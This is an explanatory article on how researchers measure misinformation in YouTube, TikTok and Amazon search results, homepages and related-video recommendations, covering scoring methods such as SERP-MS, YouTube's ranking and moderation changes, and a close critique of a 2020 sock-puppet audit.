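# Misinformation in search results, homepage feeds and related-video recommendations

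## The three surfaces and how misinformation on them is counted

YouTube, TikTok and Amazon hold far more videos or products than anyone could look through, so they use software to select and rank a few. People see these ranked lists mainly in search results, in the homepage feed, and in the recommendations beside an item they are already viewing. The industry calls these three places surfaces. Any surface can carry false claims about vaccines, elections or cancer cures, and since 2019 researchers have tried to measure how much of this content appears on each one. Most of them study YouTube. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which almost half of US adults reported getting news on YouTube.

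Results differ on which surface has the most misinformation, partly because researchers count it differently. Two teams can take the same list of ten videos and report quite different amounts.

### What a person meets on each surface

In search, the person states a need, and the wording is most of what the platform has to go on. Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, contrast two patients who have the same worry but ask for very different videos. One types "natural ways to shrink a breast lump" and the other types "breast lump biopsy procedure".

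The homepage appears before the user has searched for anything, so the platform has to choose what to show without a query. YouTube calls its homepage "primarily a personalized surface" and shows signed-in users a mix of recommendations, subscriptions and news. Without a watch history, it has little to base recommendations on. Chouaki and colleagues found that a fresh browser got no homepage recommendations until it had watched one video (they used a sports clip). Users who have turned watch history off and have no significant earlier history see a search bar and a menu. Researchers therefore can't study YouTube's homepage recommendations for a user with no history, and whatever they do to make recommendations appear becomes part of what they measure.

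Related videos are recommended based on the video being watched. They appear beside or below it, and if autoplay is on, the top one starts when the current video ends. YouTube calls the whole panel "Up Next". Researchers mostly use the name for only the top video and record the next few recommendations separately, so a figure for "up next" in a paper may describe one video or a list.

TikTok's main surface, the For You page, is like a homepage that starts playing a stream of videos as soon as the user opens the app. TikTok says most of its users spend their time there. Videos play before the user has chosen them, whereas on YouTube's homepage the user sees a title and thumbnail and can pass over them. TikTok invites new users to pick categories of interest and shows a general selection of popular videos to those who don't. YouTube's short-video player, Shorts, works similarly.

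Shopping sites have the same three surfaces, with products in place of videos. Amazon has search results, a homepage of recommendations, and product pages that recommend other products. In one audit, *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), researchers collected about 526,000 items from Amazon's search results and 182,000 from its homepages over 14 days.

The software behind these surfaces draws on different information about the user.

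### What counts as misinformation

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, define misinformation as false or inaccurate information that people spread whether or not they mean to deceive. Disinformation is a narrower term for falsehoods designed to cause public harm or make a profit. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, choose the broader term because they are interested in any false content, whatever the motive. That suits this kind of research, since a coder can see what a video claims but usually can't see why someone made it. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), however, define misinformation as deliberate in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*.

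Researchers also have to decide which claims are false. Much of the later work follows an audit of YouTube run in 2019, which other papers cite as Hussein and colleagues and which Juneja (2023) describes in full in *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*. It covers 9/11 conspiracy theories, chemtrails, the flat earth, the moon landing and vaccine controversies. Juneja kept only topics on which authoritative sources or scientific research back a clear mainstream view, and dropped the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 because the official investigations were inconclusive. This makes the labels easier to defend, but a study built this way can't measure how a platform handles new or contested claims, which are plausibly the ones it handles worst.

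Coders then give each video one of three labels, according to its stance on the false claim:

- **Promoting** (scored 1): the video supports the claim. *9/11 truthers attend Treason in America* consists of interviews with people who believe the attacks were an inside job.
- **Neutral** (scored 0): the video takes no side. *The Howard Stern Show and WCBS-2 On Sept. 11* shows the damage to the World Trade Center and leaves the conspiracy theories alone.
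- **Debunking** (scored -1): the video disputes or mocks the claim, or gives evidence against it. In *Bill Maher Throws Out 9/11 Conspiracy Theorists On Live TV*, the title gives the stance away.

(In a table that appears both in Juneja's thesis and in a short paper, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, the caption has the signs the wrong way round. The calculations use 1 for promoting.)

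Whether a video counts as misinformation depends on its stance, not its subject. In Jamie and colleagues' work on breast cancer, a video that mentions, questions or corrects a false claim is not misinformation, and neither is a patient's personal story, unless it promotes a harmful unsupported claim or urges people away from standard care. People can apply rules like these fairly consistently. In the 2019 audit, two coders who separately labelled 158 videos reached a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) of 0.80.

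The 2019 audit found 2,943 different videos, of which 501 were labeled debunking, 462 promoting and 1,980 neutral. Of the neutral videos, 1,667 had no conspiracy content, including a clip of talent-show auditions. The promoting label covered videos that promoted any conspiracy theory, not only the one under study. For example, a video promoting a conspiracy theory about the Kennedy assassination counted as promoting when it appeared in the 9/11 runs.

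### The kinds of study

In an audit, researchers systematically test a platform from outside by giving it chosen inputs and recording what it shows. In principle they could read the ranking code instead, but companies rarely publish it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of empirical work infers the software's behavior from its output.

In a sock puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts or browsers that imitate users, build up a history for each one, often from preselected seed videos, and record what each is then shown. In a query audit, they submit a prepared list of searches, usually from accounts with little or no history, and label the results. In a real-account audit, volunteers let a browser extension collect results from their own accounts; Juneja recruited 99 people for an audit about the 2020 US election. Studies of browsing records analyze logs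 of the pages that consenting people opened, often with the page each visit came from. In experiments on people, researchers randomly assign participants to different content or different versions of a surface, then measure what they believe or do.

Sock puppets give researchers more control than real users do, but less realism. Two sock puppets, unlike two real people, can differ in a single respect, such as the stance of the videos they have watched, so a difference in their recommendations has few possible causes. But the sock puppets of Tomlein and colleagues watched up to 40 popular conspiracy videos in a row, for as long as half an hour each, which few people do. The scripts are becoming less crude. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to run the accounts.

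### Two scores for one list

Once every item in a list has a label, the simplest summary is the average. This is the normalized score. For a list of *n* items, where *x<sub>r</sub>* is the label of the item at rank *r*,

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r$$

The misinformation score runs from -1, when every item debunks misinformation, to 1, when every item promotes it. Neutral items count as zero, so the score equals the share of promoting items minus the share of debunking items.

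The normalized score ignores order, which is a poor fit for search results, where people mostly look near the top. SERP-MS, short for search results page misinformation score, fixes this by giving higher ranks more weight:

$$\text{SERP-MS} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

In a list of *n* items, the top item gets weight *n*, the next *n* - 1, and so on down to 1 for the last. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between -1 and 1. Juneja applies it to the top ten results, so the first result has 10/55 of the total weight, about 18%, and the tenth has less than 2%.

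Take a list of five videos, with two debunking at the top, a neutral one in the middle, and two promoting at the bottom.

| Rank | Label | Weight | Label × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 5 | -5 |
| 2 | -1 | 4 | -4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 15 | -6 |

The labels add up to 0, so the normalized score is 0. The SERP-MS is -6/15 = -0.4, because the debunking videos rank first. Reversing the list leaves the normalized score at 0 but changes the SERP-MS to 0.4.

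Tomlein and colleagues recommend the normalized score for short lists without a strong order, such as recommendations, and SERP-MS for longer ordered lists, such as search results. That is sensible, but it means a paper may report its search results in one score and its related videos in the other, and the two can't be compared directly. Researchers sometimes use one score for both. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), the published version of Juneja's election audit, applies the rank-weighted score to the top ten search results and to chains of five up-next videos. Amazon's homepage needs its own variant because its products sit in ordered rows. The 2020 Amazon audit weights both the position of the row and the position of the product within it.

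Neither score is good at showing how much misinformation is present. A score near zero can come from a list full of unrelated videos, such as talent-show clips, or from one where promoting and debunking videos cancel out. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) used bots to search YouTube for COVID-19 topics from the United States and South Africa, and the average score was near -0.05. Of the top-ten results, 31.55% promoted misinformation and 36.03% opposed it, a difference of about -0.045. The 2,943 videos of the 2019 audit, taken as a single list, have a similar normalized score of about -0.01, but only 16% of them promoted misinformation.

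Off-topic items also pull a list's score toward zero if coders score them 0, as they did in the election audit. A homepage is mostly music, sport and the person's other interests, so its score will be close to zero even when the few relevant videos on it all contain misinformation.

### Prevalence and exposure

Prevalence, the simpler measure, is the share of items on a surface that promote misinformation. In the list of five it is 2/5, or 40%. Debunking videos count the same as neutral ones, so they don't offset the promoting videos. Researchers can also weight prevalence by rank. Jamie and colleagues give the item at rank *r* a weight of 1/*r*, which lowers the 40% to about 20% because both promoting videos are at the bottom of the list.

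Prevalence depends on which results are in the denominator. Jamie and colleagues collected 9,020 TikTok search results, of which 7,199 were about cancer. Their classifier marked 1,571 of those as possible misinformation, which is 22% of the cancer results and 17% of all results.

Prevalence also leaves out how much anyone uses the surface. What a person actually runs into is exposure:

**exposure through a surface = items seen there × prevalence there**

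The surface with the highest prevalence of misinformation does not necessarily cause the most exposure, because people may rarely use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a person's search results promote misinformation, compared with 3% of the items on their homepage. If they see 10 search results and 200 homepage items a week, they see 3 items that promote misinformation through search and 6 through the homepage.

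Use of the three surfaces is very uneven. YouTube wrote in 2021 that recommendations drive more of its viewing than search or channel subscriptions do. The often-repeated figure that recommendations account for 70% of viewing comes from a YouTube executive's remark in January 2018, and it combines the homepage with related videos. The balance may be quite different for any one person. Someone frightened by a new diagnosis, for example, might spend a whole evening searching.

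Prevalence figures from an audit should be used in the formula only for conditions like those of the audit. The 2019 audit used searches such as "9/11 inside job" and "anti vaccine", so its rates apply to people who search for such things, and multiplying them by every search on YouTube would greatly inflate the total. The word "seen" can also mislead because it covers very different experiences. A thumbnail that scrolls past on a homepage counts as one item, and so does an up-next video that plays to the end.

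Platforms and fact-checkers often avoid the multiplication by sampling views directly. In Google's *Transparency Report*, the violative view rate is the estimated share of YouTube views that go to videos breaking the site's rules, which cover much besides misinformation. The fact-checking organization Science Feedback does something similar from outside the platforms. For its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), fact-checkers labeled 500 posts per platform and country on five topics, including health and the war in Ukraine, with widely viewed posts more likely to be sampled. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports results of about 25% for TikTok and about 12% for YouTube. Science Feedback calls these numbers prevalence, but weighting by views makes them closer to exposure. They also cover each platform as a whole, so a video promoting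 misinformation counts the same whether viewers found it by searching or had it recommended to them.

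## How each surface is ranked and what it takes from a user's history

YouTube uses one recommendation system for its homepage and related videos, and ranks search results by different rules. It has published enough about both to predict, without consulting audits, which surface should respond most to a person's watch history.

### From billions of videos to a short list

YouTube can't run a detailed model over its whole library every time someone opens the app. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the approach YouTube still uses in outline, in which one model quickly picks out candidates and another ranks them.

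YouTube's candidate model uses a person's past activity on the site to predict which of millions of videos they will watch next. It narrows the library to a few hundred videos, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. The model also learns from other people's viewing. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who is recommended jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz. In the same way, the model could recommend anti-vaccine videos to someone who watches wellness videos, even if they have never searched for vaccines.

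The ranking model then scores the few hundred that are left. In 2016 the score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (an impression is one showing of a video to one user), in a passage that Tubefilter (2017) quotes from the paper. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by how long people watch after clicking. Engineers preferred it to the click rate alone because ranking by clicks rewards deceptive videos that people soon abandon. Some invented numbers show the difference:

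| Video | Chance of a click | Watch time after a click | Expected watch time per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait clip | 10% | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| News explainer | 4% | 5 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Conspiracy documentary | 1% | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |

Ranking by clicks would put the clip first and the documentary last, and ranking by watch time would reverse the order. So ranking by watch time demotes clickbait, but it doesn't demote a long, false film that a small audience watches to the end.

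YouTube has since added other goals. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a ranking model for related videos that predicts several kinds of behavior and combines the predictions into one score. The model also corrects for the fact that people can only click on what the system has already shown them. Without that correction, it would partly be learning from the system's past choices.

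YouTube measures satisfaction by asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. PPC Land reports that Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, more recently described the aim as long-term value to the user and said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own.

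None of these signals measures whether a video is true. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming the earth is flat. It also says it has no evidence that borderline content (its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules) is more engaging on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views each than round-earth ones. This is weak evidence because views depend partly on what YouTube recommends, so the low counts may reflect its own demotion of these videos. Average engagement is also the wrong test for a personalized system, where what matters is how well a false video holds the attention of the people the system would show it to.

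The candidate stage has changed a lot recently. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapt Google's language model Gemini to it, and YouTube now uses the result on several of its main surfaces. It works roughly like this:

1. Software gives each video a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes computed from its content. Similar videos get similar codes, and so do videos that people often watch together.
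2. Engineers train Gemini further on a half-and-half mix of watch histories and video descriptions, so that it can handle the codes alongside ordinary words.
3. They then train it on clicks. The model reads a user's watch history, some information about the user and the video now playing, and learns to produce the code of the video the user clicked. Clicks with a higher value on YouTube's reward signal turn up more often in the training data.
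4. In use, the model writes out several codes and the system looks up the matching videos. These join the candidates from other models, and the ranking stage takes over.

The new model spreads 95% of its impressions across 2.6 times as many long videos and 13 times as many Shorts as YouTube's best older model. This wider spread helps small creators. Its effect on misinformation is harder to guess, because fact-checkers are least likely to have seen obscure videos, and He and colleagues report clicks, watch time and satisfaction but not accuracy. The best-known audits of YouTube, from 2019 to 2021, tested the older system.

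### What each surface takes in

YouTube doesn't publish numerical weights, but its descriptions suggest roughly which signals matter most on each surface. It calls the current video the "main signal" for what to play next, and says the homepage relies "primarily" on watch history. For search, it lists relevance, engagement and quality as the key elements, and says only that the system "may" also consider search and watch history if the user has them turned on.

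| Surface | Main input | Part played by watch history | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | The query | Small | How long other people watched the video after the same query; signs of the channel's expertise |
| Related videos | The video now playing | Secondary | What similar viewers watched |
| Homepage | Watch history | Dominant | Subscriptions; how well the video did with similar viewers; how often YouTube has already shown it |

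The last row draws partly on what YouTube tells video makers, including a warning that some content is not eligible for homepage recommendations.

YouTube's engineers describe the same split in *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The homepage ranking model gets Semantic IDs for the candidate video and the user's watch history. The ranking model for the page where a video plays also gets the Semantic ID of the current video.

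Li and colleagues also tested how much each input matters by withholding a new content signal from some of a ranking model's input videos. The model's accuracy at predicting clicks fell by 0.04 percentage points when they withheld the signal from the watch history, and by 0.03 points when they withheld it from the current and candidate videos. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from history. But the difference between the two drops is tiny, and the model kept its older signals throughout, so the test provides little evidence about the overall weight of history on any surface.

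Watch history should affect the homepage most, related videos less, and search results least. If two accounts differ only in what they have watched and both type the same query, the query determines most of what they see. If both play the same video, their related videos should overlap a good deal, with some differences from history. When they open the homepage, there is no shared query or video to base recommendations on.

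That prediction covers only the effect of history. Related videos should react fastest to a single video, because the video now playing is their main input. When an audit's sock puppet follows a chain of up-next videos, each new video is both the current video and the latest entry in the account's history, so researchers can't tell whether the current video or the history changed the recommendations. To separate the two effects, they have to compare accounts with different histories watching the same video.

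Bots should also react more strongly than people. In He and colleagues' experiments the model's input had room for roughly the 100 most recent watches. A fresh sock puppet that has watched 40 conspiracy videos has a history made up entirely of conspiracy videos. For a person who watched five of them among the last 100, the share is 5%. (Li and colleagues say that recommendation systems are moving toward histories of 10,000 items or more, which would dilute those five videos much further.)

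A surface that responds strongly to a user's history also won't necessarily show more misinformation. After someone watches several 9/11 videos, their homepage might fill up with documentaries and news footage about the attacks. Whether it fills up with conspiracy theories depends partly on how YouTube overrides its own ranking.

YouTube users can remove their history from the system, but since August 2023 this can leave them with a bare homepage (Android Authority, 2023). Logged-out visitors still got recommendations at first, according to Neowin's *YouTube will remove recommended videos for users with turned-off watch history*. The rule now seems to be broader. YouTube's *View, delete, or turn on or off watch history* applies it to new users who haven't watched anything yet, which fits the empty homepage that Chouaki and colleagues found in a fresh browser. Search still works without a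 history, and in principle so do related videos, which can be chosen from the current video. However, Neowin listed the Up Next panel among the places that would lose recommendations.

Switching history off is the most drastic option for someone worried about being recommended false content, because it removes a whole surface, but it does not change what they find by searching.

### How YouTube overrides the ranking

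YouTube has several ways to keep misinformation down whatever the engagement signals favor, and they don't all reach the same surfaces.

| Measure | Search results | Homepage | Related videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demoting borderline videos | No | Yes, except for subscribers | Yes, except for subscribers |
| Raising authoritative sources | Yes, as part of "quality" | Yes, for news and information | Yes, for news and information |

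Demotion dates from January 2019, when YouTube said it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat or making false claims about 9/11. The change began with a very small set of videos in the United States and was to apply to less than 1% of what is on the site. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers.

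YouTube decides which videos to demote by having human evaluators rate a sample using published guidelines. The evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and doctors advise on health topics. YouTube then trains a model to predict those ratings and applies it to every video on the site.

Authoritative sources get a similar rating, based on questions such as the speaker's reputation and the expertise the subject needs. In recommendations, a higher rating lifts a video on news and information topics. In search, the system looks for signs of which channels have expertise on a subject. This could make search much safer for a query like "vaccine side effects", because hospitals and news organizations have made plenty of videos about it. It can do less for a query that only believers in a false claim would type, because there may be few authoritative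 videos to rank higher.

Information panels add context without changing rankings. YouTube says it shows fact-check panels above search results for some queries. Other panels accompany individual videos and link to sources such as Wikipedia, but fact-checkers have found these on only a minority of the misinformation videos they checked.

Search is therefore where YouTube relies most on ranking good videos above bad ones. It doesn't demote borderline videos there, so a person who searches for a false video that YouTube hasn't removed can probably find it. YouTube does demote borderline videos on the homepage and in related videos, but this gives less protection to people who already subscribe to channels that spread false claims.

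### Whether the 2019 change worked

YouTube reported in June 2019 that watch time from recommendations of borderline content had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it put the fall at 70%. The 70% figure covers only watch time in the United States on videos recommended to people who did not subscribe to the channel. YouTube later said that such content gets most of its views from other sources. It also set a goal of keeping the views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views on the site.

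Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked the claim from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and collected its first 20 watch-next recommendations. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and analyzed more than 8 million recommendations. Their browsers carried no identifying cookie, so YouTube had no user history to base its recommendations on.

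A classifier then used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate how likely it was to be a conspiracy video, giving the comments the most weight. When a person checked 340 videos, 78% of those the classifier had flagged were conspiratorial, and it had flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones.

The share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018, fell to 3% by early June 2019, and then rose again. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated the share with more weight given to recommendations beside widely viewed videos, since more people see those. This weighted share rebounded steadily after May 2019, and by the end of the study was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

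The 70% and the 40% can both be right, because they measure different things. YouTube counted time spent watching, across all its recommendations to non-subscribers. Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations, whether or not anyone clicked, on one surface and from one type of channel. They looked for conspiracy theories, which only partly overlap with borderline content. Their classifier probably missed some videos, and their numbers leave out personalized recommendations.

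It is unclear how much of the fall YouTube caused. Conspiracy recommendations were booming when it made its announcement, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal, and neither side had a comparison group to rule that out. But Faddoul and colleagues also found a shift between channels that is hard to explain without deliberate action. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterward, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of those five mixed conspiracy content with legitimate videos.

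The cleanup also varied by topic. Faddoul and colleagues found relatively few recommendations for videos on the three subjects YouTube had named, and none for videos promoting conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. YouTube still recommended videos on alternative history, prophecies and QAnon (a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government). Audits such as the one in 2019, whose topics included 9/11 and the flat earth, may therefore have tested related videos on the subjects YouTube was policing most strictly.

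Faddoul and colleagues also found that the more conspiratorial the video being watched, the larger the share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations, though the link weakened over the period. Because no watch history was involved, this pattern has to come from the video itself, which fits with the current video being the main input for this surface.

### The rules in late 2026

YouTube has removed less since then. Its *Medical misinformation policy* still bans claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that vaccines alter a person's genes, or that juicing works better than chemotherapy. But YouTube ended several of its COVID-19 rules in 2023 and has since retired the remaining standalone ones. As late as December 2024, it also measured claims against guidance from the World Health Organization and listed "denial misinformation" as a separate category. It now does neither, and uses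 the guidance of local health authorities as its standard. If a country's authority changes its advice, so does the rule, so YouTube may permit a claim that researchers would still label as misinformation.

YouTube has also widened the exceptions to its rules. In mid-December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest even if as much as half of the content broke the rules, up from a quarter. The New York Times saw the training material and reported the change in June 2025, in an article The Star reprinted as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). The exemption covers discussion of elections, immigration, race and abortion, among other subjects. Moderators were told to lean towards leaving a video up when its value as free expression might outweigh the risk of harm.

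The training material included a video claiming that COVID vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube kept the video up because it discussed recent news about the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and didn't explicitly advise against vaccination. The video later disappeared, and the Times could not establish why. A YouTube spokesperson said the company updates its guidance to reflect discussions on the platform. A year later, YouTube added a public-interest exception to its published misinformation policies. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) lists YouTube's examples, such as campaign speeches, parliamentary proceedings and debates over government action.

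Removal affects every surface, so looser removal rules could put more false content on all of them. The effect should be largest in search, because a video that moderators now leave up can still be demoted on the homepage and in related videos. Search audits from before December 2024 may therefore understate how much misinformation people would find today, particularly in long political videos.

YouTube has no rule for removing climate misinformation. Since 2021 it has banned ads on videos that contradict the scientific consensus on climate change, which cuts the maker's ad income but does not change where the video appears on any surface. TikTok prohibits climate misinformation outright. For *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, published in October 2026, Science Feedback and the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es tested both policies. They searched the two platforms for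 terms associated with climate misinformation in French and Spanish and used an AI model to flag likely violations. Fact-checkers then reviewed the most viewed videos and reported those that broke the rules, followed by others from known repeat offenders. In total they reported 163 videos on YouTube, all of them earning money, and 174 on TikTok.

YouTube answered none of the reports, and fewer than 5% of the videos showed signs of losing their ads within 72 hours. TikTok restricted a small minority, mostly by demoting them under its conspiracy theory rule, so they stayed online but appeared less often in people's feeds. It rejected all 147 appeals.

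The test shows how the platforms respond to user reports, not how well they enforce their rules overall. Every video in the sample had already got past any automatic checks the platforms run, and the investigators could not count the videos those checks had caught. They also had to infer from outside whether YouTube had withdrawn ads, and they waited only 72 hours. Still, the fact-checkers had reported specific, widely viewed videos to YouTube, and almost all of those videos kept earning money.

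## Bot audits that compare the amount of misinformation on each surface

If YouTube describes its ranking accurately, watch history should change the homepage most, related videos less and search results least. Testing this requires running the same accounts through all three surfaces at about the same time, which few teams have done. The best-known attempt is *It Is Just a Flu* (Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues, 2022), with main results from December 2020. It concluded that people are more likely to meet pseudoscience in search results than on the homepage or in related videos. Its figures show this, but the order of the three surfaces depends heavily on what the researchers searched for.

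### The December 2020 audit

They first trained a classifier to recognize pseudoscience. In August 2020 they collected 6,600 videos by searching for COVID-19, the flat earth, and the anti-vaccination and anti-mask movements, and paid crowdworkers to sort them. The classifier, trained on the sorted videos, uses a video's title, description, tags, transcript and top comments. Their definition of pseudoscience is wider than the "promoting" label in other audits. It covers conspiracy theories, views that contradict the scientific consensus, and unfalsifiable beliefs, and their examples include astrology and meditation.

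Next, the researchers set up three Google accounts, each with the profile of a 30-year-old woman. One watched 100 popular science videos, another watched 100 popular pseudoscience videos, and the third watched a mixture of the two.

They settled on 100 videos after a test with a separate new account. The account watched short COVID-19 pseudoscience videos one at a time and returned after each to the same reference video, where the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations. After 22 videos, every recommendation on the list had appeared in an earlier round, and they took this as the point where YouTube had learned the account's interests. The test is loose because the pool of earlier recommendations grows every round, which makes a full match more likely, but 100 videos is well above 22.

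For comparison, they used a browser with no Google account or history, along with YouTube's Data API, which lets programs request search results and related videos directly.

The researchers recorded the top 30 homepage videos 50 times, at ten-minute intervals, because the selection changes from visit to visit. They also ran six search queries ("COVID-19", "coronavirus", "anti-vaccination", "anti-vaxx", "anti-mask" and "flat earth") 50 times each and kept the top 20 results. For related videos, a bot ran one of the queries, watched a random video from the top 20, then watched a random one of its top ten recommendations, and continued for five hops. It made 50 such walks per query. The researchers did not count the starting video because it came from search. Between runs they deleted each account's new activity to keep the watch history as they had built it.

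The first author then checked every video the classifier had flagged and threw out the false alarms. This left the following shares of pseudoscience among the different videos each user met:

| Surface | Pseudoscience account | Logged-out browser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage (top 30) | 9.8% | 1.9% | 5.2 |
| Search results (top 20) | 10.9% | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| Related videos (five hops) | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3.0 |

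Search has the highest share of pseudoscience in both columns, but that share is nearly the same for the two users, while their homepages differ by a factor of five. A pseudoscience history added 7.9 percentage points to the homepage, 2.4 to related videos and 1.1 to search, which is the order expected from YouTube's description.

Watch history appears to affect search more when the pseudoscience account is compared with the science account than with the logged-out browser. Pseudoscience made up 6.6% of the science account's search results and 9.8% of the logged-out browser's, and the pseudoscience account's share was about 1.7 times the science account's. Taken at face value, these figures mean that watching science videos reduces pseudoscience in search results and that watching pseudoscience hardly increases it. The homepage shows the opposite pattern. The science account's share there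 was 2.4%, no better than the logged-out browser's 1.9%, and the share is much higher only after someone has watched pseudoscience.

### How few videos the search figures rest on

The search results varied far more by topic than by user.

| Search topic | Pseudoscience account | Logged-out browser | Science account |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anti-mask | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
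| Anti-vaccination | 18.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Flat earth | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |

(For the science account on the flat earth, the paper's text has 18% and its results table has 15%. Only the table's figure fits the overall 6.6%.)

These percentages probably come from a handful of videos. Fifty runs of one query return mostly the same 20 or so results, and the researchers counted each video only once. Out of 20 videos, 20% is four and 15% is three. For the anti-mask query, 4.8% matches one video in 21 and 9.5% matches two. So on both topics the science account's advantage may be a single video, which is too small a difference to show that watching science videos protects anyone.

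The overall search figure also depends on the mix of queries. The 10.9% matches a plain average over the six queries, and the two about COVID-19 returned no pseudoscience. Without those two, the figure would be 16.4% for the pseudoscience account and 14.8% for the logged-out browser. If the researchers had searched only for COVID-19, search would have been the surface with the least pseudoscience, since the pseudoscience account's walks from COVID-19 videos still led to 2.1% pseudoscience.

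Papadamou and colleagues credit the 0% to YouTube's efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. That is plausible, but the audit can't separate the effect of YouTube's policy from the effect of the query's wording. "Coronavirus" is what anyone might type for news of the pandemic, and in December 2020 broadcasters were publishing many videos that matched it, whereas "anti-mask" and "flat earth" name a movement and a belief.

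The 0% result was also found under YouTube's 2020 rules, which the company has since retired. Its parent company, Alphabet, has promised a way to return for creators whose channels YouTube closed for repeatedly breaking its COVID-19 rules, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*.

The position of pseudoscience in the results also varied by topic. For the anti-vaccination and anti-mask queries, its share rose further down the list, so someone who looked only at the first few results would have seen less of it. For "flat earth", more of it was in the top five.

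### Comparing a topical search with an untopical homepage

The bigger trouble with the headline is that the researchers gave search a topic and gave the homepage none. Each search was for one of the subjects under study, and four of the six queries named a fringe movement or belief outright. The homepage could contain anything, including music and sport. A prevalence figure for any surface is really a product of two things:

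**share that is pseudoscience = share on the topic × share of on-topic videos that are pseudoscience**

Almost all the results of a search for "flat earth" are on the topic, so the first factor is close to 1. On a homepage it could be much smaller. Suppose 30% (an invented number) of the pseudoscience account's homepage dealt with science, health or conspiracy theories. Then about a third of those videos would have been pseudoscience, three times the rate in search. If 90% of the homepage did, the rate would have been about 11%, the same as in search. The audit doesn't show which is closer, because it merged science videos and irrelevant ones into a single "other" category.

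The search figure estimates what someone sees after searching for the flat earth, while the homepage figure estimates what YouTube offers someone who hasn't searched for anything. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing them is a poor way to tell where people in general are at risk. Results for ordinary searches, such as songs, football highlights or how to fix a tap, would presumably contain very little pseudoscience.

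Ranking the surfaces by exposure instead of by share can reverse their order, even with the audit's own numbers. If the audit's shares held for a single visit, the pseudoscience account's homepage would show about three pseudoscience videos among 30, and a search would show about two among 20. Most people probably also open the homepage far more often than they search for any of these topics. For the logged-out browser, however, one of these searches would show about two pseudoscience videos, compared with 0.6 for one homepage visit.

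Related videos fall in between. The share of misinformation depends on how many hops the researchers count, because each walk starts on a topic and can wander off it. In *MythTriage*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) measured this drift for myths about opioid addiction, such as the idea that treating it with medication only swaps one drug for another. They ran 73 queries through the API, without user history, and collected the top ten results under each of four sort orders. For every video, they took the top four recommendations, then the top four for each of those, down to five levels. The recommendations date from December 2024.

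Search again had the highest share of misinformation, with about 20% of results supporting a myth, compared with 4.9% of first-level recommendations and 0.3% at the fifth level. But the share of videos opposing the myths also fell, from 30% of search results to 16.4% at the first level and 1.3% at the fifth. Much of the drop in misinformation therefore occurs because the related videos are no longer about opioids.

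Counting only videos that take a side removes most of this drift. Supporting videos made up 40% of these in search (20 out of 50), about 23% among first-level recommendations and about 19% at the fifth level. The share in search is still higher, but by a factor of under two instead of four. Some of the remaining gap may come from the sort orders, since sorting by date, views or rating brought up more myths than YouTube's default order.

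Most of these queries were terms like "fentanyl" and "methadone clinic", which don't name a false belief the way "flat earth" does. Even so, the share of results supporting myths ranged from 2% for Narcan, an overdose treatment, to 36% for kratom, a drug that sellers falsely promote as a safe alternative to opioids.

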